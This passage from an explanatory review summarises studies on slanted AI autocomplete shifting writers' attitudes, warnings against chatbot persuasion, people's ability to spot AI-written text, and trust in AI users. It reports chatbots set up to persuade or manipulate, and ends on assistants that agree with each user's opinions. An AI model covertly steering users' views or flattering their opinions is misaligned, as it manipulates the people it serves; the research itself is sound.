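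These odds ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence because what people write also shapes the suggestions they get. Someone who starts a sentence about cyberbullying is likely to get a suggestion about cyberbullying, but would have written about it anyway. People who write longer posts may also see more suggestions and cover more topics.

Comparing the groups with each other largely avoids this problem, because the slant each person got was random. The group with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and the group with the positive assistant wrote more about connecting with people around the world. The assistants influenced what people wrote about, but it is less clear how much difference each suggestion made or how much the assistants influenced the words people typed themselves.

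Bhat and colleagues think reactive writing may also help explain why attitudes shift. People tend to find arguments more persuasive when they have elaborated on them, as writers do when they support a suggestion with their own experience. The researchers did not test this and describe their work as "not strictly causal".

### Do warnings help?

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", their co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, but "nothing helped".

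The failure of debriefing also matters for the ethics of this research, because the debriefing after the 2023 experiment may not have undone the shift in participants' views. The overview of pros and cons they received with it may have been more useful.

Warnings have reduced chatbots' influence on users' views. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a chatbot set up to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In one experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant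 difference.

Warnings may work better against chatbots because people can easily recognise a chatbot's arguments as someone else's, and can discount them if they know it is trying to persuade them. It may be harder for people to discount an argument they have already accepted, reworded and illustrated with a story from their own lives.

The wording of the warning may also matter. Science News compares the warning in the writing experiment to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which gives people no reason to expect a slant. Naaman says the researchers told people the AI would be biased, which suggests a more explicit warning. The writing experiment was also smaller and split its participants among several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Researchers would have to test the same warning with both a chatbot and a writing assistant to find out whether the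 setting makes the difference.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), another kind of disclosure, an overview of an autocomplete assistant's supposed values, led participants to use fewer of its suggestions. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards those values, so the overview may have made people warier of the assistant in general rather than better at spotting a slant. If reading suggestions is enough to shift attitudes, using fewer of them may not prevent that shift.

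### Changing the interface

Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside the biased suggestions. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI so that "at least I know that the seed is mine", he told Science News.

Bhat and colleagues propose building a similar precaution into the software. Assistants could make inline suggestions only when it is clear what the writer wants to say, so that they speed up the writing without redirecting it. Suggestions that might change the topic or stance could appear less often and in a sidebar, where people can consult them deliberately. The researchers also propose offering several alternatives instead of one polished sentence, and showing how each would change the surrounding text.

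Bhat and colleagues did not test any of these changes. Some could be hard to get right, because the software would have to detect when a writer's direction is clear and predict which suggestions might alter it. Offering alternatives might also achieve little if they all come from the same slanted model, since they could all favour standardised tests, for example.

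## Can people recognise AI-written text, and does AI use reduce trust?

Readers usually have to guess whether AI helped write a text, and when Jakesch first tested such guesses, they were hardly better than chance. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-presentations, the short texts in which people describe themselves on dating, job and hosting sites. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time.

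The researchers collected real profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and Guru, a site where companies hire freelancers. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on the Airbnb profiles, and the newer GPT-3 on each of the other two sets, to produce profiles of the same kind. Participants read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated, and rated each on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

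Participants were right about the Airbnb profiles 52.2% of the time. Neither money nor feedback made a difference in the other two experiments. In the dating experiment, the researchers offered half of the participants a $3 bonus for getting at least 9 of 12 profiles right, and this group was right 51.6% of the time. In the job experiment, half of the participants learned after every answer whether it was correct, and they were right 51.2% of the time.

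### Why people guessed wrong

Participants agreed with each other slightly more often than if they had guessed at random. Since they rarely did better than chance at recognising AI-written text, Jakesch and his co-authors concluded that people shared some mistaken ideas about how AI writes.

To find these ideas, the researchers first asked participants to explain one of their judgements. Many said that details about family life suggested a human author. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, so the researchers also measured about 180 features of the profiles. Software computed most of these, and 1,300 other crowdworkers marked which profiles seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical.

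After narrowing the list to 15 features, the researchers ran two regressions. One estimated how each feature affected the odds that participants suspected AI, and the other estimated how it related to the odds that AI had really written the profile. An odds ratio above 1 points to AI, and one below 1 to a human author.

| Feature of the profile | Odds ratio for suspecting AI | Odds ratio for AI having written it |
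|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Participants correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI. They also took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI, but both were signs of a human author. Contractions such as "I'm" made profiles seem human, although they were a weak sign of AI. First-person pronouns and family words also made profiles seem human, but they did not indicate whether a person or an AI had written the profile. The models had trained on real profiles, where such words are common, so they probably used them about as often as people do.

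Participants might have done better if they had ignored most of these cues. Someone who guessed "AI" whenever at least a third of the crowdworkers who read a profile called it nonsensical or repetitive, and "human" otherwise, would have been right 58.8% of the time. This rule pools the impressions of two or three readers, though, so comparing it with one participant's guess is a little unfair.

Each cue had only a small effect on its own. The researchers ran three more experiments, one for each setting, to test whether the cues could fool people in combination. They generated many new profiles, used the earlier judgements to predict which ones people would take for human, and kept the top fifth. New participants judged 65.7% of these selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% of profiles by real people. For the selected job profiles, the figure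 was 71%.

One of the selected job profiles begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and calls its supposed author "a master at none", which resembles what readers expect from a person. The researchers got this result by choosing from the output of the model they had, without needing a better one. But they can't say exactly which cues produced it, because for the Airbnb profiles they let a language model learn the pattern of people's judgements without giving it the list of features.

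### AI accents

Jakesch and his co-authors doubt that education can do much to improve people's intuition, since new models may invalidate whatever people learn. They also think a notice on every message with an autocompleted phrase would be excessive and people would ignore it. They instead propose that AI systems write in an "AI accent", a recognisable style that readers would associate with AI without having to read a label. At a minimum, the systems could avoid the informal language that people wrongly take as a sign of human writing.

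But deceivers could avoid the accent. Someone running a romance scam could use a model without one, or have another program remove it. If honest companies used the accent, readers might get used to it and even become more trusting of AI text that lacked it.

An accent would also be awkward in a writing assistant. People who accept a suggestion want it to sound like their own writing, and would probably edit out a style that marks it as someone else's. The proposal makes more sense for a customer service bot, which doesn't have to pass for human.

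### Later studies of detection

The figure of 50% to 52% measures how well people recognised profiles written by GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now several generations old. Some people later became very good at recognising AI-written text, because the chatbots that followed had a distinctive style that nobody intended.

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge whether non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words were written by AI. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and half were AI versions written to the same headlines. The four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing recognised 56.7% of the AI articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for AI, so they were practically guessing. The other five, who often used language models for writing or editing,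 recognised 92.7% of the AI articles in the first round and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI.

These five then judged four more sets of articles, 300 in all, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, an OpenAI model built for longer reasoning. Russell and colleagues found that the five's majority vote was wrong about only one article. It was right about all 60 in the last set, for which the researchers had given o1-pro a list of the clues the experts had used and told it to avoid them.

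The experts most often mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", and next most often predictable sentence patterns. The inexperienced readers made similar mistakes to Jakesch's participants. They expected humans to have better grammar than AI, and they suspected any fancy word, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused.

One of the five experts recognised only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles, and none of those written to avoid the clues, because this reader relied on an old cue and took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Individual experts also made false accusations, and one wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the set with Claude. A majority vote corrects such errors, but a teacher who suspects a student usually has only one opinion to go on.

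Feedback can help ordinary readers too. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Those who were told the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs but tended to assume that the more readable one was human. Feedback partly corrected this assumption. Without feedback, participants were least accurate when they were most confident.

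It isn't clear why feedback worked here but not in Jakesch's job experiment. The Czech participants saw both texts side by side, which makes differences easier to spot. Also, GPT-4o was told to continue the start of a human text in the same style, whereas Jakesch and his co-authors trained their models on tens of thousands of real profiles. That training may have left less of a consistent AI style for participants to learn.

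Milička and colleagues also found that people who used AI more often were no better at the task, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. But they asked only how often people used language models, not what for. Editing a chatbot's drafts for a living probably teaches someone more about its prose than asking it for recipes every day. Russell and colleagues also selected their five experts partly by results, since they found one nearly perfect reader and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Such a small, selected group can't show how well frequent users do in general.

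Length and genre probably also matter. An article of several hundred words has room for invented quotations and a vague, optimistic ending, both of which the experts noticed, while a dating profile of 60 to 90 words has little room for either. In Jakesch's experiments, longer profiles were no easier to judge, but none had more than 90 words. His participants typically spent 14 seconds on each profile, while Russell and colleagues' pay rates imply that their readers spent roughly four to eight minutes on each article and its written explanation.

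All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and text from later models may lack some of the features that made earlier AI text recognisable. None of the studies tested texts in which a person had accepted a few inline suggestions, so the experts may not be able to recognise AI use in such texts.

### Do people trust someone less for using AI?

A reader's guess that AI wrote a text can affect trust even when the guess is wrong. In *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness* (2019), Jakesch, French and colleagues asked people to rate Airbnb hosts from their profiles. Humans wrote all of the profiles, so any effect of AI on the ratings had to come from participants' beliefs about it. Participants rated how likely each host was to keep a clean home, care about guests and not cheat them, and the researchers averaged the answers into a trust score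 from 0 to 100.

In the first of three experiments, some participants believed AI had written all the profiles, and others believed the hosts had written them. Both groups gave an average score of 66.6. In the second, participants were told that AI had written some profiles and hosts had written others. The more they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they tended to trust its host. The researchers called this the "Replicant Effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

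The third experiment tested whether suspecting AI authorship causes the distrust. The researchers picked 15 profiles that people found AI-like and 15 that they found human-like, and told only some participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts the rest. Participants who thought hosts had written everything trusted the AI-like profiles slightly more than the others. Believing the profiles were mixed lowered the AI-like profiles' trust score relative to the human-like ones by about 3 points without labels, 4 points with labels, and 5 points when participants first had to rate how likely each profile was to be AI-written.

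In the same experiment, profiles that people called "definitely human-written" scored 16.6 points higher than those they called "definitely AI-generated". This gap overstates the effect of suspicion, because someone who dislikes a profile for other reasons may also be more likely to think AI wrote it. The randomised comparison gives a better estimate of 3 to 5 points, which is only about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

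According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), later research also found the effect in chats, online dating and email. One reason may be that a message tells the reader less about its sender if AI helped to write it. A kind apology, for example, is weaker evidence that the sender is kind if AI may have supplied the kind words. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people considered messages labelled as AI-assisted less informative about the sender's moral character.

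### Trust with money at stake

People may say that they distrust AI users and still cooperate with them. Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, tested this with 1,637 people in a trust game. One player has 10 points, each worth 10 cents, and decides how many to send to a partner. The points sent are tripled, and the partner decides how many to return, so the first player profits only if the partner returns more than was sent. Before the first player decides, the partner writes a message to encourage trust, either alone or with inline suggestions from GPT-3.5.

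In the first experiment, senders gave similar amounts whether or not their partner had an assistant, and whether or not they knew about it. In the larger second experiment, each sender read eight messages, four of them written with the assistant. Messages written alone earned slightly more points, but senders reported trusting both kinds of writer equally. People with the assistant spent less time writing, so they earned clearly more points per minute.

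Telling senders about the AI made no meaningful difference in the second experiment either, although those who were told saw a mixture of the two kinds of message, which is when the Replicant Effect should appear. People may have got used to AI writing since 2019. Or perhaps the Airbnb participants thought AI had generated the whole profile, while a player with an assistant could still write most of the message. In both experiments, AI-assisted messages tended to earn fewer points when more of their words came from AI, but this is weak evidence because most people used the assistant either hardly at all or for almost everything.

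The game also tests a narrow kind of trust. A stranger who reads one message before sending up to a dollar mainly needs to know whether the other person will pay some of it back. Purcell and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to doctors and patients or to romantic partners, for whom sincerity matters more. The result is still good evidence that using a writing assistant does not always reduce trust.

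### Retouched faces and avatars

AI can also change how a speaker looks. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, showed 2,000 people six short videos of speakers describing someone they knew. Three speakers were telling the truth and three were lying. The researchers used Microsoft Teams features to make two altered versions of each video, one with smoother skin, better lighting and a virtual background, and one with an animated avatar in place of the speaker. Some participants saw one version throughout, while others saw a mixture.

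| Average trust in the speaker (0 to 1) | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw one version | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Participants who saw a mixture | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

As with the Airbnb profiles, the difference was largest when people saw a mixture. In that case, avatars scored about 0.08 points lower, or 0.3 standard deviations, and even retouching lowered scores slightly. The drop was much smaller when everyone appeared as an avatar. People may judge an avatar mainly by comparison with the real faces next to it.

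The altered videos also made participants less confident in their judgements, but no worse at telling truth from lies. Participants were no more likely to accuse avatars of lying, and they believed speakers in 58% to 62% of cases whichever version they saw. People can apparently find someone less trustworthy without concluding that what the person says is false.

Navajas Fernández and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that people catch liars by their faces, since an avatar hides most facial cues. But there was little accuracy to lose, because people's average success at spotting lies in earlier research was 54%, and these participants seem to have done about as well. The researchers paid a bonus to anyone who judged at least five of the six videos correctly, and 289 people earned it, compared with about 220 expected from random guessing.

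### Trust in the assistant itself

These studies all measured trust in a person who uses AI, which is different from trust in the AI. Someone may rely on a chatbot for advice and still think less of a colleague who uses it to write a condolence note.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) studied how sharing a user's opinion or personality affects trust in an AI assistant. They had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the model a side to argue and an extroverted or introverted personality. Participants trusted the assistant more when it shared their opinion, and also found it warmer, more competent and more persuasive. Sharing their personality did not have the same effect,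 and introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did.

Participants found an assistant that agreed with them more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Eder and colleagues suggest that models may be unusually good at persuading opponents. Part of the difference could also arise because people who give a strong answer in one survey tend to give a milder one in the next. This tendency would move opponents towards the assistant's side and supporters away from it, even if the conversation had no effect.

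However, the drift towards milder answers can't explain the average change. Participants moved about 0.2 points towards the assistant's side overall, and because the researchers chose that side at random, the drift should cancel out. The conversations did persuade people, and distrusting an assistant that disagreed with them was apparently not enough to prevent this. Participants in Jakesch's co-writing experiment had even less protection, since most did not report noticing a slant.

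The preference for agreement also gives companies a reason to build assistants that adapt to each user's opinions. Eder and colleagues worry that such an assistant could reinforce what each user already believes. The assistant in the co-writing experiment, by contrast, pushed everyone towards the same view.
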